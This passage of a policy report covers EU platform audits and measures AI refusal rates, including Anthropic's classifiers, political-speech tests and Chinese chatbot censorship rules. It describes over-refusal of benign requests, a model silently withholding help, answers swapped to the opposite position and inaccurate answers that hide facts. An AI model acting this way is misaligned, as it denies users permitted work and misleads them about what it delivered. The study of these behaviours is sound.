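Each very large platform or search engine must hire its own auditor (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025) and pay for the audit (Google, *DSA Audit Implementation Report*, 2025). To protect the auditor's independence, the fee may not depend on the result, the auditor may not have sold the company other services in the previous twelve months, and it may not serve the same company for more than ten years in a row.

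The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Auditors give a positive, positive with comments or negative opinion on each obligation. One negative opinion makes the overall result negative.

Auditors must reach "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not absolute certainty that the platform complies. This is more demanding than "limited assurance", which only requires an auditor to state that it found no evidence of a material error. Most auditors in the first round followed ISAE 3000, a general international standard for auditing non-financial information.

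Most auditors checked the platforms' transparency reports by reading documents, interviewing staff and comparing samples of the published figures with internal data. For automated moderation, they checked whether the platform had published the required indicators of accuracy and error. Neither Zornetta nor KPMG describes an audit in which the auditor re-examined a sample of automated removals to calculate its own error rate.

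Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, found a similar lack of technical depth in the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They studied the rules on recommendations, advertising and minors, not moderation. They propose that auditors create accounts that imitate users, then record how the platform's algorithms respond. Auditors could test a filter in the same way by uploading posts whose correct treatment they already know, as researchers have done with YouTube's Content ID.

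### What the auditors concluded

Several negative findings in the first round, published in late 2024, concerned figures on moderation:

- X had left error rates and safeguards for its automated systems out of its transparency report. It also declined a live discussion with the auditor about its moderators' qualifications and language skills.
- Booking.com had omitted accuracy rates for five official EU languages and misreported the number of orders it had received from national authorities.
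- Zalando's auditor applied the company's own method to its internal data and got different numbers from those Zalando had published.

LinkedIn's auditor reached no conclusion on the company's transparency report because LinkedIn had no documented list of the systems and steps that produced it. Zalando's audit came closest to an independent measurement. The auditor recalculated the company's published figures but did not check whether its moderation decisions were right.

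KPMG compared the first two rounds. The last four rows of the table give the share of negative opinions on particular duties.

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services in the comparison | 19 | 23 |
| Positive opinions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative opinions | 11% | 6% |
| General transparency report | 31% | 22% |
| Moderation staff and accuracy by language | 31% | 14% |
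| Telling users the result of a complaint | 15% | 24% |
| Telling people who report content the result and how to challenge it | 15% | 43% |

KPMG sees steady improvement overall, although 19 of the 23 services still received a negative overall opinion in 2025. Auditors also continued to find transparency reports that omitted the accuracy and error rates of automated tools. Negative opinions on notifying users became more common, and people who aren't told the outcome or how to challenge it are less likely to appeal. A low appeal rate may therefore partly reflect poor information.

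The improvement is hard to interpret, and KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, has an interest in the system's reputation. X is the clearest example. In the first round, its auditor, FTI Consulting, found nine breaches, by Zornetta's count, and was the only auditor to issue negative opinions on a platform's management of systemic risks. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on those risks and then hired BDO instead. In the second round, X received no negative opinion on any individual obligation, though its overall result was negative because of the Commission's open investigations. X may have improved some of its practices, but the change of auditor is at least as likely to explain the better opinions.

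BDO also withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating X. An industry group that includes BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG recommends this practice on the grounds that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The public therefore gets no audit opinion on the subjects that most concern the regulator.

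The number of services with negative findings in the first round of audits is uncertain. Zornetta's summary table lists breaches at eight of the nineteen services, while KPMG states that every service except Wikipedia had at least one negative opinion. Auditors used different categories, which Zornetta and KPMG each had to regroup. Zornetta's table also shows no breaches for Zalando, although she describes one in detail elsewhere.

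In 2025 Wikipedia went from no negative audit opinions to the highest share of any service. This may be partly because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every obligation in the article.

Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that some reports from the third round had still not been published by 1 December 2026. In one published report, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, after the company again refused to introduce site-wide age verification. Scott and Jahangir point out that the reports do not address whether platforms keep users safe.

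### Audits without a benchmark

Zornetta concludes that the first audits confirmed that platforms' disclosures are unreliable even when the law requires them. Auditors found material inaccuracies at nearly every platform she examined. She also criticises the audits because few auditors systematically compared a platform's transparency report with its entries in the Commission's database. FTI, for instance, accepted that X had met its duty to submit statements of reasons, although X's own report listed 19,828 automated actions for breaches of its terms and the database contained no X entries marked as automated.

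Her evidence is strong on the quality of reporting but shows much less about the quality of moderation, because a platform can keep good or poor records however accurate its filters are.

When the Commission consulted on the audit rules in 2023, before the first round of audits, large auditing firms complained that the draft contained no criteria for judging compliance. They argued that requiring auditors to write their own criteria would make results impossible to compare and might compromise the auditors' independence. The Commission left the criteria open because it wanted good practice to develop. Solarova and colleagues also warn that rigid standards might not suit different platforms or keep up with changing algorithms.

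Platforms have set their own benchmarks where the law doesn't specify one. The law requires them to send statements of reasons to the database "without undue delay", and YouTube set itself a limit of four days. Its auditor found that it had missed that limit for 14% of its statements, a share that would have been lower if YouTube had chosen a longer limit.

The rules do not specify an acceptable error rate for automated moderation. An auditor could therefore approve a report in which a platform correctly states that 30% of its automated removals were wrong. Zornetta recommends developing common methods and benchmarks with help from outside experts and civil society, and routinely comparing platforms' reports with the database.

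Auditors could measure error rates by checking a random sample of removals, since platforms must give them access to internal data, algorithms and testing environments. But the audit rules do not require such a check, and a company has little reason to pay for one.

These audits will soon cover an AI provider, because the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). But search engines have fewer duties than platforms. In the first round of audits, auditors treated Bing and Google Search as exempt from the requirement to report accuracy by language. The rules on complaints and outside dispute bodies apply only to online platforms, so users probably cannot use them to appeal when ChatGPT refuses a request.

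## AI refusals where no law prescribes them

AI providers refuse many requests that no law requires them to refuse. A law requiring safeguards would add to these voluntary refusals, so the error rates of voluntary refusals are the baseline for judging the law's effect. Published rates range from 0.05% to more than 90%, largely because they measure different things.

### Trained refusals and separate classifiers

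Providers train the model itself to decline some requests. People or other models score its sample answers, and training adjusts the model until it avoids the kinds of answer that scored badly. Because the model learns from examples, it can refuse a harmless request that resembles a harmful one.

Some providers also run separate safety classifiers on prompts and answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, one of the company's most capable models, describes its classifiers for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the exchange. If it does, a weaker Claude model answers instead on most interfaces.

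Anthropic offers vetted users the same model as Fable, but with looser classifiers, as Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics in the company's tests, while Fable's classifiers still block some harmless cybersecurity work. The classifiers therefore seem to cause most of the model's over-refusal, although the two findings concern different subjects.

Much of the over-refusal is deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. When the company released Fable 5 in June 2026, it made this "safety margin" larger than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it also blocked almost all biology questions because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. In the threshold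 model, fear of a catastrophe raises L just as a fine would.

Stricter training can also make models refuse harmless requests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more benign ones. This trade-off is not inevitable. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests well and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

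### Published error rates

Most of the classifier figures below come from Anthropic, so they do not represent the industry. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an early version of the classifiers on chemistry exam questions, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported on its successor. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026), Zhang, Xia and colleagues had Claude check its own conversations for signs of misuse. Two benchmarks cover biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) put research questions to several models, and *BioFirewall* (2026) had Claude models screen biological sequences for hazards.

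| System | Published rate | Items tested | Who or what judged them harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | 0.38% increase in refusals | Harmless queries | Anthropic |
| The same classifiers | 1.50% blocked | Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam | They are published exam questions |
| The same classifiers | 26.05% blocked | Chemistry questions from GPQA, a harder exam | They are published exam questions |
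| Successor classifiers | 0.05% refused | Real traffic | Nobody, since the rate counts all refusals |
| Fable 5's classifiers, June 2026 | Triggered in under 5% of sessions | Real sessions | Nobody, since the rate counts all triggers |
| Fable 5's self-assessment | 1% wrongly flagged | Conversations with Fable 5 | A stronger classifier |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% refused | 12 benign biology prompts, five times each | The benchmark's designers |
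| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.7% refused | The same 12 prompts | The benchmark's designers |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.6% refused | Benign biological sequences | The benchmark's designers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6% refused | Benign biological sequences | The benchmark's designers |

The two rates from real traffic include correct blocks, so they are not false-positive rates. A refusal rate of 0.05% means the classifiers wrongly refused at most one request in 2,000, but it does not show what share of the refusals were wrong. The 1% from Zhang and colleagues measures disagreement between two AI systems, and the flags it counts help prioritise conversations for human review rather than block them.

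The RefusalBench percentages come from only 12 benign prompts. The published confidence interval for Opus 4.7, 82% to 96%, seems to treat its 60 answers as independent, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Wording can also change refusal rates. Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the full set of prompts in their original form but 86.7% under one alternative framing.

BioFirewall's results show why over-refusal rates are hard to interpret alone. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 declined to screen similar shares of toxins (82.8% and 76.4%), but Sonnet refused almost six times as many benign sequences. Opus was therefore better at telling toxins from benign sequences, not just more permissive. Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined to screen a sequence, but it also cleared every toxin.

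Two widely used general benchmarks, OR-Bench and XSTest, consist of safe prompts that sound dangerous. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 962 hand-filtered prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest. Another language model labelled each response a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal counted towards the refusal rate. Such tests are useful for comparing models, but these rates do not estimate how often ordinary users are refused.

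### Why real traffic and chosen prompts give different rates

Suppose a share s of harmless queries is borderline. If a classifier wrongly blocks a share b of those and a share o of the rest, its overall false-positive rate is

sb + (1 − s)o.

With s = 1%, b = 26% and o = 0.1%, the overall rate is about 0.36%. The values of s and o are invented, but the example shows how the same classifiers could raise the refusal rate for harmless queries by only 0.38 percentage points and still block 26% of hard chemistry questions. A chemist would be refused much more often than someone asking for recipes.

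Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. But Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, found that the safeguards switched him to a weaker model at the start of essentially every session, according to the news report *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Even "Hello" could trigger the switch.

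Science tests show a similar concentration. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards intervened. If the testers counted blocked questions as wrong, the classifiers blocked about 40% of the questions that the model could otherwise have answered correctly.

The provider's definition of a mistake also lowers the false-positive rate. Anthropic does not count a block as a false positive if the request is "dual-use", meaning it could serve good or bad ends. Fable 5 blocks virology and molecular design on purpose, so blocking a vaccine researcher's lawful request can count as correct. Platforms' published error rates have the same limitation.

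### Customers and governments change the threshold

In August 2026, about two months after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic changed the model's biology classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Staff had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe benign uses in detail, then retrained it. No law required the change, but Anthropic had a commercial reason to fix mistakes because the blocked users were its own customers.

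Government pressure has also led to stricter safeguards. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers reported a weakness in Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It also trained a stricter classifier. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more benign requests during routine coding. It accepted the extra false flags even though its tests had found that weaker models could do everything described in the report. This fits the threshold model, but it is only one case, and Anthropic did not publish how large the increase was.

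By September, Fable 5.1 was blocking significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5. To compare them, Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity traffic from older models and had a language model decide which sessions were purely defensive.

### Lawful but controversial requests

The Future of Free Speech has also tested how often models from eight AI providers refuse political prompts. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) gave each provider's model the same 64 lawful prompts on subjects such as reparations for slavery, transgender athletes and the origin of COVID-19. Twenty-four prompts asked for the arguments behind a position, and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one. The researchers classified the answers themselves and counted an answer that contradicted the request as a refusal. The table shows refusal rates calculated from their acceptance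 rates.

| Model | Arguments refused | Facebook posts refused | All refused, 2025 | All refused, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Meta's Llama 4 | 0% | 7% | 5% | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0% | 7% | 5% | – |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 15% | 9% | 54% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 0% | 32% | 20% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21% | 20% | 20% | – |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 42% | 27% | 64% |
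| Alibaba's Qwen3 | 25% | 60% | 47% | – |

Only the two Chinese models refused to set out arguments, and they did so only on subjects sensitive in China. The other refusals depended on what the user wanted to do with the text. Claude explained every position but declined 42% of requests to write a post promoting one.

Refusals fell at all three companies with figures for both years, most sharply at Google and Anthropic. The 2025 test used more prompts, which may explain part of the change. But a few easier prompts would hardly explain why Anthropic went from refusing all requests for Facebook posts in 2024 to refusing 42% in 2025. Companies can evidently loosen their safeguards considerably within eighteen months when no law fixes the standard.

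Providers' published rules were a poor guide to how their models behaved. Mistral scored only 4 of 16 points for its terms and policies but answered 95% of the prompts, while Anthropic scored 7 and answered 73%. The rules were also mostly too vague for an outsider to tell whether a given refusal followed them, so the test can measure refusals of lawful requests but not whether those refusals were mistakes under the provider's own rules.

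The researchers chose the prompts by consensus, submitted each one once and tested only in English. With so few prompts, a difference of a few percentage points between models means little.

### Criticism of governments

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions and is funded through a trust set up with Meta's money, ran a larger test in March 2026. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, researchers asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or do not enforce them.

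The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The researchers sent the requests in English from Australia, where none of those foreign laws applied, and switched off the cloud services' additional content filters. People labelled a sample of responses to develop automatic classifiers, which labelled all 13,524 responses in the full study. On a separate sample, the classifiers agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time.

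The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The Oversight Board says it cannot determine the cause. In the commentary *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor thinks inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. But the results count against some simple explanations.

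Training data alone probably doesn't explain these refusals. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so it would probably affect most models similarly. But Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests, while Gemini 3 Pro, from the same company, refused 30% of those about restrictive places. Training data could still contribute. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places despite its strong protection of free speech, perhaps because so much writing about Taiwan concerns its dispute with China.

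Taiwan's result is also evidence that caution about local law does not fully explain the refusals. Turkey's result is too, since Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer against President Erdoğan. But legal penalties came up in Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning for almost all the requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, and it refused to write nine of ten flyers against them. A model's stated reasons do not reliably explain its behaviour, but this pattern suggests that what Gemini 3 Pro had learned about those laws played some part.

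General safety training can explain why most models refused flyers more often than poems, since flyers might lead to action on the street. It could also explain why the models refused requests for material on violence about as often for permissive places (94%) as for restrictive ones (92%). It cannot by itself explain why the country mattered for flyers and poems. It seems most likely that training teaches a model to avoid putting people at risk and that the model associates some countries with risk. When models advised against protesting, they mentioned risk in 57% of answers about restrictive governments and 12% of those about permissive ones.

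Researchers could test this by describing an invented country to a model and changing only the country's laws. They could also give a model the same requests before and after its safety training.

### Answers that conceal a refusal

An AI system can withhold help without openly refusing. The clearest case is Fable 5, which Anthropic deliberately made less useful for developing advanced AI models. At launch, the model did not tell users when these safeguards were active, so a benchmark that counts refusals would have recorded none of these cases. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the relevant passage in Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It soon decided to make them visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

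Sending a request to a weaker model has a similar effect on the refusal count. The user gets an answer, so the diversion doesn't look like a refusal, but the answer may be worse. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, although those tasks may also have been harder.

A model can also write something other than what the user requested. In *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, a companion to the eight-provider test, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University generated questions from news headlines and asked GPT and DeepSeek models for posts on both sides. Neither model refused any request. But when asked for a post answering "no", each model wrote one answering "yes" 22% of the time. When asked for a "yes" post, GPT wrote a "no" post 11% of the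 time and DeepSeek did so 13% of the time.

Greene and Shapiro attribute such restrictions to companies' design choices, arguing that the large commercial models probably have similar training data. The variation between topics supports this view, since GPT resisted arguing against free speech and DeepSeek resisted saying that China destabilises the Middle East. But the identical 22% could mean that both models handle negative answers badly. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the posts, and its errors may account for some of the apparent switches.

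Even open refusals are easy to miscount. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) checked by hand 67 responses flagged as refusals by a filter that mainly looked for typical phrases. Four were substantive answers about North Korea that contained such a phrase. The check covered only flagged responses, so it could not find vague or evasive answers that the filter had missed.

A better measure would compare the quality of a model's answers with and without its safeguards, using requests that independent experts had judged harmless. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so this comparison is technically possible for the classifiers. Measuring the quality lost to trained refusals would require a version of the model without safety training, which outside researchers can rarely get for the leading commercial systems.

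## Chinese chatbots under a legal refusal standard

China's rules are the closest existing example of a law that requires AI safeguards. Providers of public chatbots there must prevent prohibited outputs, and a national standard sets numerical limits on how often a model may answer questions it should refuse and how often it may refuse questions it should answer. Researchers have measured how Chinese chatbots respond to political questions, but most of those questions concern subjects that the government wants suppressed, so the results are better evidence of censorship than of over-refusal.

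### Registration before launch

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent content that, among other things, incites subversion, harms the nation's image, undermines social stability or spreads false information.

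The measures treat the provider as the producer of what its model writes, so it lacks the protection that the DSA gives hosting services. If the provider discovers illegal content, it must stop generating it, correct the model through further training or similar steps, and report to the authorities. Regulators can apply the penalties in several other laws or, where those laws have no relevant provision, issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. No article penalises a provider for refusing to answer a lawful question.

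Services that could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers about this process in 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* and found that it worked more like licensing than registration. A company gives the regulator's provincial office test accounts before launch. If the regulator dislikes the model's answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds. The lawyers disagreed on some details, such as whether provincial offices run the tests themselves, and the procedure may have changed since.

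By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The government does not publish unsuccessful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many services the process delayed or whether regulators ever sent a model back for refusing too much.

In the threshold model, registration makes L very large before launch, because a few unacceptable answers can hold up the entire product.

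### The two refusal tests

The detailed requirements are in national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which all run chatbots in China, helped to draft it. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, so it is not legally binding in itself. But according to its introduction, it supports filing and registration, so a company that ignores it may struggle to launch a chatbot.

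The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of core socialist values, nine concern discrimination, and the others include commercial violations, infringements of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. A model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to elicit illegal or unhealthy information, and it must answer all others.

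An appendix, marked "for reference", describes how to test this. The provider builds three banks of questions and updates them at least monthly.

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum number drawn | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
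| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The four European laws have no equivalent of the test in the last row. Its question bank must include at least 20 questions on each of 13 subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups, "heroic martyrs", gender and health. A provider therefore cannot pass by refusing everything that mentions Chinese politics.

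Other parts of the standard make refusing safer than answering. A refusal contains none of the listed political or discriminatory content, so it will usually pass both the first test and the second. For a specialised model, such as a medical chatbot, the should-not-refuse bank may also omit subjects outside the model's field, but the should-refuse bank must then include them. Declining a harmless question about Chinese history would then count as a correct refusal.

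The tests may also miss refusals that come from separate filters. The standard defines "model-generated content" as what the model produces before any further processing, and the test concerns "the model's refusal behavior". On a literal reading, the 5% limit does not cover a keyword filter that stops a question before it reaches the model. Yet the standard also calls for providers to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. Providers must use tools such as keywords or classifiers to monitor what users type, and suspend service to users who repeatedly enter prohibited material.

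### What a 5% limit can detect

With 300 questions, a model passes the third test if it refuses no more than 15. If the questions were a random sample of harmless ones, a model that wrongly refuses 5% of all harmless questions would pass about 57% of the time. A model that refuses 3% would pass 98% of the time, and one that refuses 8% would pass only about 3% of the time. The test can therefore distinguish a clearly acceptable model from a clearly unacceptable one, but it cannot reliably distinguish a rate of 4% from one of 6%.

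The should-refuse test has the same margin, since the model may answer at most 15 of 300 questions. A model with a true error rate of exactly 5% on each test would pass both about a third of the time, if the two results are independent.

But the provider writes the questions, so they are not a random sample. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 40% of harmless questions that touch on politics and 0.5% of other harmless questions. If 30 of the 300 questions are political, the model will refuse about 13 and probably pass. If 150 are political, the same model will refuse about 61 and certainly fail.

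The required subjects limit this freedom only slightly, since the standard does not specify how difficult the questions must be. A question on China's political system could ask how many provinces the country has or why a minister lost his post. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, likewise concludes that a model can meet the limit and still refuse many harmless questions close to sensitive subjects.

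Regulators can check the provider's work. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's guide to the 2024 draft, explains that companies submit their question banks and that the authorities also run their own tests before launch. The guide cites NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, as saying that provincial regulators often want better scores than the standard requires. NetEase advises companies to show that their models refuse at least 97% of the questions they should refuse.

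That margin makes statistical sense, because a model that truly refuses 97% of such questions would meet the 95% requirement in about 98% of fresh samples of 300. Bit Wise mentions no corresponding demand for fewer wrongful refusals. If regulators press for a higher score on only one of the two tests, companies have a reason to make models refuse more, up to the 5% limit on wrongful refusals. NetEase profits from cautious clients, however, so its advice is weak evidence of what regulators do.

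### Refusals of 145 political questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the topics from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations, and identified refusals by their typical phrases and short length. This method agreed with human and AI judgements more than 90% of the time.

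The table shows results for questions in Chinese. Some figures for length and accuracy are approximate, either because Pan and Xu tested several models at more than one randomness setting or because the figures come from the published regression results.

| Model | Year | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Average length without refusals (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | 8% | 337 |
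| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% | 22% | about 400 |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 2023 | 32% | about 18% | about 250 |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | about 9% | 447 |
| Five American models | 2023–2025 | 0–2.8% | 6–10% (GPT models only) | about 320–1,000 |

The gap in refusals is large and includes every Chinese model, but the differences in length and accuracy are less consistent. Chinese models wrote shorter answers on average even excluding refusals, but much of that difference comes from GPT-4o's unusually long answers. ChatGLM and DeepSeek wrote at least as much as GPT-4. Only DeepSeek and Ernie Bot had clearly higher rates of complete inaccuracy than the GPT models.

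Some of the inaccurate answers concealed information as effectively as a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Others disputed the premise of a question or left out the main facts. The standard's 5% limit covers only refusals, so these answers do not count towards it. The standard also requires providers to use technical measures to make answers more accurate and responsive to the user's intent, but an assessor checks only that such measures exist.

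Pan and Xu considered whether something other than regulation could explain the refusals. If Chinese training data were the main cause, models should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If Chinese models were simply less capable or more cautious, they should also have refused many of the 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and the law against domestic violence. The gap between Chinese and American models was far smaller on these questions.

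ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, was also the only one whose tested version predated the Interim Measures. This fits the idea that the measures increased refusals, but one model is not enough evidence to establish it. Pan and Xu suggest that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness. They warn that their study compares models at particular moments and does not show that regulation caused the refusals. Censorship of the Chinese internet began long before 2023, so companies would probably have restricted political answers even without a law specific to AI.

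Seven of the nine models date from 2023, and the researchers collected their results before GB/T 45654-2025 took effect. The study therefore cannot show whether the 5% limit has reduced refusals. Pan and Xu have published all 145 questions, so repeating the test with current models would take little effort.

### Where five chatbot services block

Pan and Xu mostly queried models through developer interfaces, which can bypass the filters in consumer products. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied the products themselves in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026). In March 2025, they asked five services 80 potentially sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, repeating each question five times. The table shows the share of questions that each service blocked at least once.

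| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% |

Each question version counts as blocked if any of five attempts is blocked, which makes the services look stricter than they would to someone who asks once. Baidu-Chat blocked 78% of the 240 question versions at least once, but only 42% of all attempts.

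All five services can block a question before the model answers it, and all can withdraw an answer during or after generation. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi can also stop after searching the web. When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question before the model answered, it did so in all five attempts. All four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" at this stage when it was asked in Chinese.

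Services blocked answers much less predictably. In 349 cases, a service blocked its answer to a question at least once in five attempts, but it blocked all five answers in only 29 of those cases (8%). A model words its answer differently each time, so a sensitive name or phrase may appear in one version but not in the next. If a service blocks the answer to a harmless question one time in five, a test that asks the question once will miss the problem 80% of the time.

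Output filters also blocked answers to plain factual questions. DeepSeek often withdrew its answer to "Who is the leader of China?", apparently because a correct answer contains Xi Jinping's name. Qwen answered the same question correctly, then replaced its answer with a warning about inappropriate content. Baidu-Chat repeatedly blocked its answers to a question about sources of tension between the United States and China.

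These services operate under the same law, yet Baidu-Chat blocked about thirteen times as many questions as Doubao. Either the law leaves companies considerable room to choose a threshold, or they use different methods to comply. Ablove and colleagues counted only blocks by separate filters, not refusals trained into the model, so Doubao may have relied more on training. Its low figure does not show that it fully answered the questions its filters did not block.

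The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, but the chatbots also blocked questions from users elsewhere. Ablove and colleagues, who work in the United States, found no difference in blocking when they checked from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. A company may find it cheaper or safer to run the same filters everywhere.

### Questions about other countries

CEIAS tested whether Chinese rules affect answers to questions unrelated to China. In April 2026, five months after the standard took effect, it asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and, separately, Taiwan. The subjects ranged from food and geography to elections, press freedom and the treatment of minorities. Claude, an AI model, scored each answer from 0 to 3 by how far unnecessary material about China displaced the country in the question. CEIAS counted scores of 2 or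 3 as significant.

The table shows the share of answers with significant displacement on the ten most affected topics.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

When CEIAS asked how Australia views the international order, for example, Kimi began with Australia and then praised the Chinese Communist Party's commitment to peaceful development. The topic affected the answers more than the country did. Kimi diverted 69% of its English answers about political opposition, whether or not the country was friendly to China, but all four models answered normally about food, geography and education. Across all topics, 551 of 5,760 English answers (about 10%) showed significant displacement.

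Taiwan was an exception. The models gave significantly distorted answers to 81% of questions about it, including some about food and geography. When asked about Taiwanese cuisine, Qwen began its answer by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

CEIAS thinks the regulations probably caused the spillover. A model trained to give approved answers about human rights in China might easily learn to give them whenever human rights come up. The official slogans in the diverted answers support this explanation. Qwen's low rates suggest that a company can meet Chinese requirements with less spillover, although Qwen was also one of the strictest models on Taiwan.

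The size of the effect is less certain. CEIAS asked each question once and reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, which may add their own instructions or run modified versions of the models. It also tested only Chinese models. Including others would probably not change the finding about Communist Party slogans, but it would show how often the scoring model flags ordinary references to China.

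Other studies found effects beyond Chinese politics or outside China. CEIAS cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Mentioning politically sensitive details in a request, such as that the code was for use in Tibet, made severe security flaws up to 50% more likely. *Guided Intelligence*, a report published by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who build products on Chinese models struggled to remove the official messaging.

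### Intended censorship and error

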